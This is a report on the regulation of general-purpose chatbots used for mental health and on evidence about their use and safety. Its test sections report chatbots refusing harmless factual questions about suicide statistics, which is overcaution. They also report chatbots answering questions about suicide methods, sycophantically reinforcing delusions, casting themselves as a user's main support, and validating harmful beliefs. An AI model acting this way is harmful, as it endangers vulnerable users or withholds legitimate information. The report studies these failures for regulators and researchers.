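# General-purpose chatbots used for mental health: whether they are medical devices, and who should regulate them

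## Chatbots, medical devices and the bodies that regulate them

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that can converse on almost any subject. They run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write replies. Their makers offer them for writing, coding, study and everyday questions, but many people also turn to them for help with anxiety, depression or a crisis. In the UK, the EU and the US, a product, including standalone software, is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease. Health regulators control the sale of these devices. The makers of general-purpose chatbots have not registered them as medical devices, and whether the law requires them to is disputed.

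### Types of chatbot

A general assistant is a chatbot that a company sells for any task rather than for a health purpose. A purpose-built therapy chatbot is one that its maker designs and offers for mental health support or treatment. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a paper for mental health clinicians, gives Woebot and Wysa as examples, both of which deliver structured psychological or wellbeing exercises. Makers can market a therapy chatbot as a medical device if they get it certified, as *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* notes, whereas ChatGPT and similar products are at the unregulated end of the spectrum.

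Companion chatbots such as Replika are designed to simulate empathy, remember past conversations and maintain an emotional connection from one day to the next, according to *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on the rules for these products. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* distinguishes companions from character platforms, where users create chatbots and publish them for anyone to talk to.

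A health mode is a part of a general assistant set aside for health questions. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT in January 2026 and opened it to adult users in the US that July (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, and the assistant uses that information to explain test results or help them prepare for appointments. OpenAI keeps these conversations in a separate space and describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

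Third parties also customise general models for health. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) reports that 1,055 customised health chatbots were available in September 2024, and that 59% of them posed as medical experts, for example with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name. None had approval under the device rules of the EU, the US or Australia.

The same language model can run a general assistant, a companion and a therapy chatbot. The law distinguishes them mainly by the purpose for which the maker offers the product, so a general assistant can end up being used as a companion or therapist without any change to the software. Evidence about one kind of product does not readily apply to another. For instance, a trial of a structured therapy program is little help in predicting how an open-ended assistant will answer the same patient.

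### The life of a medical device

A simple app can illustrate how device regulation works. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer is worth 0 to 3 points, and the total indicates how severe the symptoms are. Suppose a company writes an app that shows the questions and adds up the score.

The company must first work out whether the app meets the definition of a device, a step that regulators call qualification. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and devices. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, its guidance for makers of mental health software, states that a product qualifies if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality. Measuring symptoms of depression is a medical purpose. Software does not have enough functionality if it only stores information, passes it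 on, shows fixed text or does a sum that the user can easily check.

The bare PHQ-9 app can therefore fall outside the medical device rules in Great Britain, but only if the company explains to users how the tool works and what its limits are, and shows in user studies that a typical user can spot a wrong score and correct it without a calculator. This exemption comes from British guidance, and a company that wants the EU's CE mark cannot use it. If the app flags worrying scores using a formula that users cannot easily check, or uses AI to interpret the answers, it becomes a medical device in Britain too.

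If the company takes that step, it has to find the app's risk class, which determines how much outside scrutiny the app will face. The classes run from Class I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to Class III. The company then needs clinical data to show that the app is safe and does what the company claims under normal conditions of use. That might mean comparing the app's flags with the judgement of clinicians who interview the same people. The company would also have to plan for users who report thoughts of suicide or self-harm, since the ninth question is about such thoughts.

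The maker of a Class I device itself declares that the product conforms. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation has to check it. In Great Britain this is an approved body, which reviews the clinical evidence, risk management, quality systems and instructions for use, among other things, according to the UK government's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025). The British company then registers the app with the MHRA and may put it on sale. In the EU a notified body does the review, while in the US the federal regulator generally does it itself.

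After that, the company must still watch how the app performs, report serious incidents to the MHRA, investigate them and correct faults. Regulators call this post-market surveillance, and Britain tightened its rules on it in June 2025. The company must also review every change, because a new function can move the app into a higher risk class.

All this works best for products that change little once they are on sale, but AI products often change. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA proposed staged authorisation, in which a new AI model starts under close supervision and tight limits, and its permitted uses widen as evidence accumulates. The commission also proposed monitoring devices throughout their working lives in place of a single approval, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government accepted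 all 44 of the commission's recommendations the following month (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). The proposed monitoring is for AI-enabled medical devices, so it would apply to a general assistant only if the assistant qualified as one.

### Why the maker's purpose decides

Whether a product is a medical device has traditionally depended on what its maker intends it to do. UK and EU law call this the intended purpose, and US law calls it the intended use. Keeping a mood diary in an ordinary notebook or weighing out tablets on kitchen scales therefore does not make either product a medical device.

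There are good reasons for this design. Most of the rules apply before a product is sold, when it has no users whose behaviour a regulator could examine. A maker also has much more control over its own claims than over its customers. A company can only prove that a product works if it has stated what the product is for. Without some such limit, device regulators would be responsible for a large share of ordinary consumer goods.

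A maker cannot avoid the rules just by how it labels a product. The MHRA looks at adverts, websites and social media as well as instructions, and accepts that monitoring how people use a product can help to establish its purpose. But makers can still present a product as something milder than treatment. US law, for example, excludes general wellness products, which only encourage healthy habits, from device regulation. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) observes that many LLM chatbots are presented this way and so avoid the federal regulator's evaluation, although people use them for emotional support.

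General assistants are hard to fit into this system. A user can ask one for the PHQ-9, and it will ask the nine questions, add up the score, comment on the result and suggest what to do next, in between unrelated tasks such as writing a cover letter. A general assistant meets the British functionality test, since the MHRA's guidance counts even a sign-in form as high functionality if a generative AI chatbot collects the answers. Whether it is a medical device then depends on its purpose, and a general assistant has no single purpose to examine. This also makes the later steps harder, because the risk class, the clinical evidence and the outside review all depend on knowing what the product is for.

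Whether regulators treat a chatbot as a medical device can also depend on how it words a reply. *Reaching the last mile?* considers a chatbot that answers health questions. If it gives general information, regulators will probably treat it as an unregulated wellbeing product, but if it tailors its answers to the individual patient, they may regard it as suggesting treatment. A general-purpose chatbot can give both kinds of answer within a few minutes.

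Data & Society, a US research institute, made a similar point in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Its researchers found that LLMs regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many chatbot developers deliberately use words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device status. This is strong evidence that chatbots are used differently from how they are labelled, but it does not settle the legal question, because under a test based on intended purpose, widespread use is at most evidence of what the maker intends.

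Regulators accept that their current frameworks fit generative AI poorly. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials discussed more suitable ones at an industry conference in Boston in October 2026.

### The MHRA's 2023 position

The usual starting point in the UK is a short MHRA blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (March 2023), which covers ChatGPT and Bard (later renamed Gemini). The MHRA considered LLMs that serve only general purposes "unlikely to qualify as medical devices" if their developers make no medical claims for them. It considered an LLM likely to qualify if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that it can serve one. The agency acknowledged that such products may struggle to meet the requirements, for instance because a company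 that builds on another firm's model may lack the documents to show how that model was made, but it refused to exempt them for that reason.

"Unlikely" allows exceptions, and the post was general guidance, not a decision about a particular product. It also came almost three years before ChatGPT Health, which is harder to classify because it works on a patient's own medical records, although OpenAI disclaims diagnosis and treatment. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in January 2026 that it would not offer the product in the UK and EU until it had worked through further compliance measures. Those measures could concern data protection as well as device law, so the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI regards the product as a device.

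The MHRA was no more definite in November 2026, when it announced a trial scheme for regulating mental health AI. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research that 37% of adults have used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. The agency added that some of these chatbots "may have medical purposes" and come under device rules, while others may not, but it did not name which ones.

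### The regulators

In the UK, the MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments and technologies work well enough, at a reasonable cost, for the National Health Service to use them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires many online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced AI models for serious risks.

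Each EU member state has a national authority that polices medical devices on its market. Notified bodies, which the national authorities appoint, check higher-risk devices before they go on sale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. It consulted outside advisers on generative AI for mental health, using examples that included a hypothetical prescription product for patients with major depression. The advisers hesitated to recommend this product for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not the product is a medical device.

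States pass their own AI laws, and their attorneys general can investigate and sue companies. States also license doctors and therapists through professional boards. The law firm briefing *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (Cooley, 2026) notes that the national federation of medical boards set up a group in May 2026 to draft guidelines on AI in medical practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal Department of Commerce, evaluates advanced AI models and works on standards with the companies that make them. It has no role in approving medical products.

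### A contested description

Critics sometimes call general assistants "unregistered medical devices". Nobody has registered these products, but people disagree about whether they meet the legal definition of a medical device.

*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should treat LLMs with therapy-like functions as medical devices, and points to documented harms, including suicides. It puts more weight on what the software does than on what its maker calls it. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, also starts from the legal definition and argues that health chatbots can be devices despite their disclaimers. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) disagrees, arguing that chatbots' advice involves neither a clinical relationship nor a personalised diagnosis, and that companies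 are already adding safeguards, such as training ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to professional care.

Some critics of the current regulation accept that it does not cover general-purpose chatbots. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) places these chatbots outside the FDA's software rules because companies usually market them as productivity tools, and treats this as a gap in public safety. The young adults' health advocates and other participants in *Managing vulnerability* wanted campaigns to have AI companion tools classified as medical devices. These critics want the law, or how it is applied, to change. "Unregistered" is the wrong word for a product that the current rules do not cover.

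The legal status of a general-purpose chatbot used for mental health does not settle who should check how well it performs in that role. If it is a medical device, health regulators already have the authority to act, though they may lack the methods to test a product with unlimited uses. If it is not, the people who rely on it face the same risks, and consumer or online safety regulators, AI institutes or a new body would have to check it.

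## How people use general chatbots for mental health and how well the chatbots respond

### Surveys of use

The MHRA's figure of 37% matches the result of a poll that Censuswide, a market research company, ran for the charity Mental Health UK a year earlier. Censuswide questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over between 27 October and 3 November 2025. The charity's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% said they had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The charity does not print the full question, but it says the 37% combines the answers "Yes, regularly" and "Yes, occasionally", so the figure includes people who have asked ChatGPT about stress a few times as well as those who confide in it every night.

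The 37% also includes people who used purpose-built therapy chatbots. Most users in the poll (66%) had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, while 29% had used products such as Wysa or Woebot. On those numbers, about a quarter of UK adults have used a general assistant for their mental health. Use of either kind of chatbot for mental health was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 64%, and fell to 15% among those aged 55 and over. Men (42%) were more likely than women (33%) to report using one.

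Other British polls are broadly consistent with the 37% figure. AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support* reports that a third of the 2,000 UK adults surveyed by the AI Security Institute used chatbots for emotional support or social interaction. Only one in 25 did so daily. Gifford (2026), in *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?*, cites a YouGov poll in which 59% of UK adults said they would never talk to a chatbot about their mental health, which still leaves a large minority who might.

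US estimates vary much more. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had asked an AI tool for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30 and 30% among people without health insurance. Among all adults, 11% had looked up symptoms or general information, 11% had asked for coping advice, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion.

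In a February survey, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A December 2025 poll for George Mason University found that 53.6% of respondents use AI to help manage stress, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

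The gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone, since the George Mason poll, with 507 respondents, has a margin of error of only four or five percentage points. Wording probably explains part of it. The George Mason poll counted anyone who used a chatbot to help manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", which could include asking for a breathing exercise before an exam. KFF counts people who only look up symptoms, but Pew's phrase "emotional support" excludes them. KFF's estimate is the most useful of the three because it specifies a period and a purpose, and because KFF sampled respondents randomly and published its method in detail.

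*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. These shares are higher than KFF's partly because they exclude people who don't use AI.

The research institute RAND found that the share of American adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November, as AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* reports.

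Evidence for the EU is thinner. *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports on a Bournemouth University survey of nearly 31,000 adults in 35 countries. Overall, 61% said they would be happy to use AI for counselling, compared with 41% in the UK. The survey measured willingness rather than use, so it doesn't show how many people in the EU use AI this way.

### What the companies' data show

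Companies can see what people type but publish little of it. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT conversations contain signs of a serious problem.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
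| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users appear in more than one row.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If the October 2025 rates still held then, about 1.35 million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

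Those totals are rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably. Its detection system also can't catch a useful share of the real cases without raising some false alarms. An automated system can also miss people who hide their distress, and the signs it detects in text are far from a diagnosis.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classed about 0.34% of Claude conversations as psychotherapy or counselling, according to *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*. The paper estimates that there are over 384,000 such conversations a month by multiplying that percentage by the 113 million people who used Claude's web app in June 2025. This assumes one conversation per person, so the true number could be much higher.

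Surveys and company data differ so much mainly because they count different things. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 1,000 messages in a year, and 37 of them each send ten about their mental health. A survey that asks whether they have ever used the chatbot for this purpose will find that 37% have, while the company's records will show 370 relevant messages out of 100,000, or 0.37%. The gap widens if the company looks at a single week, when most of the 37 will not have raised the subject, or counts only emergencies, as OpenAI does. Surveys are therefore better for estimating how many people a badly designed chatbot could affect, and company data for estimating how often users bring it a crisis.

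### Responses to suicidal thoughts

Researchers usually test chatbots by sending them messages from an invented user and rating the replies. Tests from 2025, now mainly of historical interest, found large differences in the chatbots' first replies. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* tested six models with statements that would oblige a US therapist to stop and assess the danger, and mental health experts rated 180 replies. Claude 3.7 explicitly acknowledged the risk every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in most replies, but the ChatGPT, Grok and Llama models did so in fewer than half. ChatGPT expressed empathy in every reply, so a sympathetic tone did not mean that a model would acknowledge the risk.

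RAND's comparison from the same year, which *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises, found that Gemini would not answer even harmless factual questions, such as how many people die by suicide in the US each year. ChatGPT and Claude, however, directly answered some dangerous questions about suicide methods.

By September 2026, chatbots almost always recommended outside help in their first reply to a user who expressed suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user opened each conversation with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide risk scale. The statements ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations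 it did so in its first reply. Nearly all of these first recommendations named a specific service, such as a crisis line.

People in a crisis often turn down help, so the researchers were more interested in whether the chatbot kept recommending it after a refusal. The user declined each recommendation, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always stopping after the first. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

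A chatbot that gives up on its recommendation sooner does not necessarily give worse replies. The four Claude models in the test rarely repeated their recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation almost every time, but it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies after the user had changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

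Two of their other findings are easier to judge. Chatbots that were quick to stop recommending help were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, whereas suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to connect the person with others. Chatbots urged users to seek help after a refusal in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those replies.

A language model coded the content of the replies. One human rater checked 100 of them and agreed with about 91% of the model's judgements. The bigger limitation is that the researchers tested the chatbots through the interface for software developers. The consumer apps may add instructions and safety features, so their users could get different answers.

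Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products themselves. Most of the team work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. A language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly person, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning to act on them. Each product went through 120 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, playing down the danger or taking the place of professional care.

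GPT-5.5 showed at least one of these behaviours in 48.3% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46.7%. Most were isolated lapses, averaging 2.1 and 1.4 per conversation respectively. Five or more harmful behaviours occurred in 10% to 23% of conversations with these two models, 28% to 43% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65% to 100% with Grok 4.3. Grok averaged 12 per conversation, as many as the least harmful of the Character.AI and Replika companion products tested, so a chatbot sold as a general assistant is not necessarily safer than a companion.

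These rates depend heavily on the judge, GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. The six experts whom Liao and colleagues consulted reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not GPT-5.4's verdicts on the conversations, and a third of them disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care". All the characters were Singaporean, and some of the products may handle Singaporean expressions of distress less well than American or British ones.

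The two 2026 tests would lead a buyer or regulator to different conclusions. One of Google's models came first for persistence in repeating a recommendation, and Anthropic's models came last. Anthropic's models did best at avoiding harmful replies, while another Google model was average. The two tests did not use the same models, but the contrast still shows that a ranking depends on what the testers choose to measure.

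### Responses to delusions and mania

When a user has delusions, the danger is often that the chatbot agrees too readily. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to go along with what users believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes sycophancy as the main way chatbots reinforce delusions, and cites evidence that training a model to sound warmer makes it more likely to validate false beliefs.

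Tests have repeatedly found that chatbots can reinforce users' delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews several of these tests, including one in which many models confirmed the user's delusions and another in which every model reinforced them. It criticises the tests for relying on simulated conversations. Researchers have to guess how a deluded user would write and how quickly their beliefs would escalate, and a wrong guess could make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

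*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that a disproportionate number of reported cases involve a first episode of psychosis, and that earlier research had not tested how models respond to people in the phase before psychosis becomes acute. At that stage a user may only seem unusually interested in coincidences, and no single message would alarm a reader. The AI can also become part of the delusion, for instance if the user believes it has chosen them for a mission. A test that uses only separate, obviously delusional statements would miss both situations.

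In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. An updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of its replies, up from 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI set the standards itself. It also deliberately chose hard cases, so the 8% failure rate does not apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

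Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies across OpenAI's mental health tests. Their disagreement leaves doubt about which replies were good and limits how precise any score based on such ratings can be.

OpenAI's figures combine mania with psychosis and related symptoms, so they do not show how well the model handles mania alone. Mania may be harder to spot than psychosis. Someone in a manic state might ask for help with an extravagant business plan at four in the morning. A chatbot that treats this as an ordinary work request could encourage them without confirming any false belief.

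### Evidence of benefit

Both of the 2026 suicide tests used simulated users, so they can show whether an answer was good by some standard, but researchers have to study real users to learn whether the answers help anyone.

Interviews give the most detailed account. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who said a professional had diagnosed them with conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. All used general assistants for support, 16 of them at least once a day. Many valued getting help at once, and one had been told to expect a wait of four months or more for professional support. Others used ChatGPT to break a worry into manageable steps, or to say things they found embarrassing. One said they had told ChatGPT things they had withheld from their therapist, which may have brought relief but left the therapist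 less well informed.

The participants also set limits, finding the assistants useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. That is encouraging, but the study could not show that people keep to these limits when they are most unwell. Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who are at particular risk of delusions or mania. They also recruited only current users, which left out anyone who had stopped using a chatbot because they found it harmful.

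Larger surveys also report more benefit than harm. Two thirds of users in Mental Health UK's poll found chatbots beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. KFF found that 85% of people in the US who had asked AI about their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, although only 27% were very satisfied. Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that their health has improved, especially when the product tends to agree with them.

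The argument that chatbots give people access to support is stronger, but it applies to a minority of users. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports a Yonder survey of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the previous year. Three in five had done so instead of using formal support such as a GP or talking therapy. Of that group, 18% said they could not get formal support, 11% said the available options did not meet their needs, and 31% said they preferred AI. A chatbot may be better than nothing for someone on a waiting list, but it should be compared with a therapist if the user could see one.

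It is also unclear how often chatbots lead people to professional care. KFF found that 42% of people who used AI for their mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. Some of them may have planned to anyway, and some of those who did not follow up may not have needed professional care.

The best test of whether a general assistant improves people's health would be a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use it or not and then compares their symptoms. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a randomised trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. That trial examined how chatbot use affects people's emotional and social lives, not whether ChatGPT can treat depression or anxiety. Purpose-built therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms in trials, but those results don't show whether general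 assistants do too.

### Evidence of harm

Some users also report harm. In Mental Health UK's poll, 11% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health said they had received harmful information about suicide, 9% said that chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions. The psychosis figure, if taken literally, would be about 4% of all UK adults, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.07% of weekly users in whom OpenAI detected possible signs of psychosis or mania. Respondents may have understood the symptoms loosely, and OpenAI's system may miss many cases. The poll is good evidence that some users believe chatbots have harmed them, but it can't reliably show how many have developed psychosis.

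Most users may notice little effect on their loneliness. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a US poll of 496 people in which 45% said chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10% said they felt less lonely and 5% said they felt lonelier. The other 40% had never used a chatbot.

A much larger study, of 20,847 US adults, found that people who used chatbots more often for personal matters reported worse symptoms of depression and anxiety, whereas use for work or school had no link with depression, according to Particle.news' *Study Links Frequent Personal Use of AI Chatbots to Higher Self-Reported Depression*. Personal conversations with chatbots might be harmful, or depressed people might be more likely to seek comfort from a chatbot. The study that Gawel reports fits the second explanation, since it found that people in severe distress are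 more likely to turn to AI. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from a survey taken at one point in time. They would need to follow the same people over time or, better still, run a trial.

The most serious harms are known mainly from individual cases. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. A case like this can prove that a particular failure is possible. If the conversations survive, they show exactly what the chatbot replied, including whether it recommended help or discouraged the user from talking to someone else. That is enough to justify fixing a dangerous fault, even before anyone knows how common it is.

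A single case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The person might have told someone else or no one. A collection of cases also cannot show how common such deaths are. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so some people who die by suicide will have used it recently even if it had no effect on them. Researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots to find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

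Researchers have also begun to study the full chat logs of people who developed delusions while using a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looks for patterns in how the user and the chatbot behave in severe cases. Such logs are more reliable than a user's memory and can give test designers realistic material. But because the researchers chose people who had already come to harm, the logs cannot be used to estimate how often the same replies leave other users unharmed.

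Complaint counts have a similar weakness. Mind had received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but such concerns made up nearly 10% of its total between January and July of that year. Harm may have increased, but heavy press coverage could also have made people more likely to mention a chatbot when they reported a problem.

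## When software counts as a medical device in the UK and the EU

In UK and EU law, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends, so a general-purpose chatbot's status depends on what counts as evidence of that purpose.

### The legal definitions

The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply in Great Britain, while the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies in EU member states and Northern Ireland. The British regulations still implement a 1993 EU directive that the MDR replaced, so the main purposes that make a product a medical device are almost the same under both.

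| Purpose relates to | UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | EU MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation | The same, plus prediction and prognosis |
| Injury | Diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation or compensation, also for a "handicap" | The same, with "disability" in place of "handicap" |
| The body | Investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process | The same, plus pathological processes and states |

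The extra words in the EU definition make little difference to chatbots, because the MHRA already treats software that predicts a mental health condition as helping with diagnosis. Many developers have to meet both British and EU rules anyway, because app stores often treat the UK as a single market and EU rules apply in Northern Ireland.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, defines intended purpose as the use of a device "according to the data supplied by the manufacturer". Those data can appear on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the medical evidence. The British definition lists only labelling, instructions and promotional materials.

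Neither definition mentions how customers use the product, what doctors and journalists write about it, or what the software itself outputs. The last omission matters more for a chatbot than for older software. If a chatbot tells a user that it can treat their depression, a regulator could argue that the reply is a promotional statement by the manufacturer. The manufacturer could answer that none of its staff wrote or approved it.

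### Court rulings on intention and function

In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the 1993 directive covered only products that the manufacturer intended for a medical purpose, according to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012). The case concerned ActiveTwo, a system sold by the Dutch company BioSemi that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. ActiveTwo had seemed to fit the directive's definition because the list of purposes included investigating a physiological process, with no mention of illness.

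A literal reading would have made everyday items such as toothbrushes and false nails medical devices, as the trade publication Hospital Pharmacy Europe pointed out. It also noted that the Court had not dealt with a product that is clearly for medical use only but whose manufacturer does not describe it that way. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports that an Advocate General, one of the Court's legal advisers, considered such a product a device whatever the manufacturer calls it. That reasoning could cover a purpose-built therapy chatbot that its maker labels a "companion", but it does not cover a general assistant, which has many uses unrelated to health.

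*When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* (Minssen, Mimler and Mak) identifies *Snitem* (2017) as the Court's first decision on stand-alone software. France required makers of prescribing software to get a national certificate. Philips France and an industry association argued that some of this software already had a CE mark as a medical device, so France could not demand a further certificate. The Court had to decide whether software is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of interactions, contraindications or excessive doses.

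The Court ruled that it is, even though the software does not act on the body. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), it also set out three limits:

- Use in a medical setting is not enough, because the manufacturer's purpose must be specifically medical. The Court cited a recital, or introductory statement, in EU law under which general-purpose software does not become a device when people use it in healthcare.
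- Software that only archives, collects or transmits data is not a device. Nor is software that only shows a doctor the contraindications from a drug's instructions.
- If a product has some modules that meet the definition and others that do not, the device rules apply only to those that do.

The recital is the legal text that most favours the makers of general assistants. But EU lawmakers adopted it in 2007, when typical general-purpose software was a word processor or spreadsheet. Unlike those programs, a general assistant can write a treatment plan itself. The rule on modules works against the makers, because a company could face device rules for a separate health mode even if the rest of its assistant is not a device.

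In *Diagramm Halbach* (July 2026), the Court gave more weight to what a product can do. The case concerned blank wristbands on which hospitals print patients' names. The manufacturer's advertising cited statistics on medical errors and said that wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the Court discounted most of this as background, because only statements about the product's own use count. The advertising described that use as identifying patients, which a name badge could do equally well. The Court also held that a device must be objectively capable of a medical function, and that the wristbands were not.

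Lawyers disagree about what this means for a product that has a medical function but no medical claims. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) argues that the objective test stops manufacturers from escaping the MDR by deliberately not mentioning a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke also warns that deleting medical language will not take a device outside the MDR, yet it reads the judgment as requiring both a medical purpose in the manufacturer's statements and an objective medical function. If both are necessary, a product without medical claims falls outside the MDR even if it has a medical function.

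The two positions are compatible only if regulators may infer the purpose partly from the function. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* reads the judgment that way. The Court did not have to settle the point, because the wristbands could not perform any medical function, whatever the manufacturer wrote about them. A general assistant presents the situation the Court left open. Courts in Great Britain do not have to follow the 2026 ruling, because it came after Brexit and interprets the MDR.

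### The EU's software guidance

EU regulators apply these principles through MDCG 2019-11, guidance they revised in 2025. Under one of its main steps, software can be a device only if it does something to data beyond storage, archiving, communication or simple search. Older EU guidance, which the Court cited in *Snitem*, compared simple search to a digital library, where the software finds information without changing or interpreting it. A general assistant that interprets what a user has written and composes a reply for that person would pass this step, but it would still need a medical purpose to be a device.

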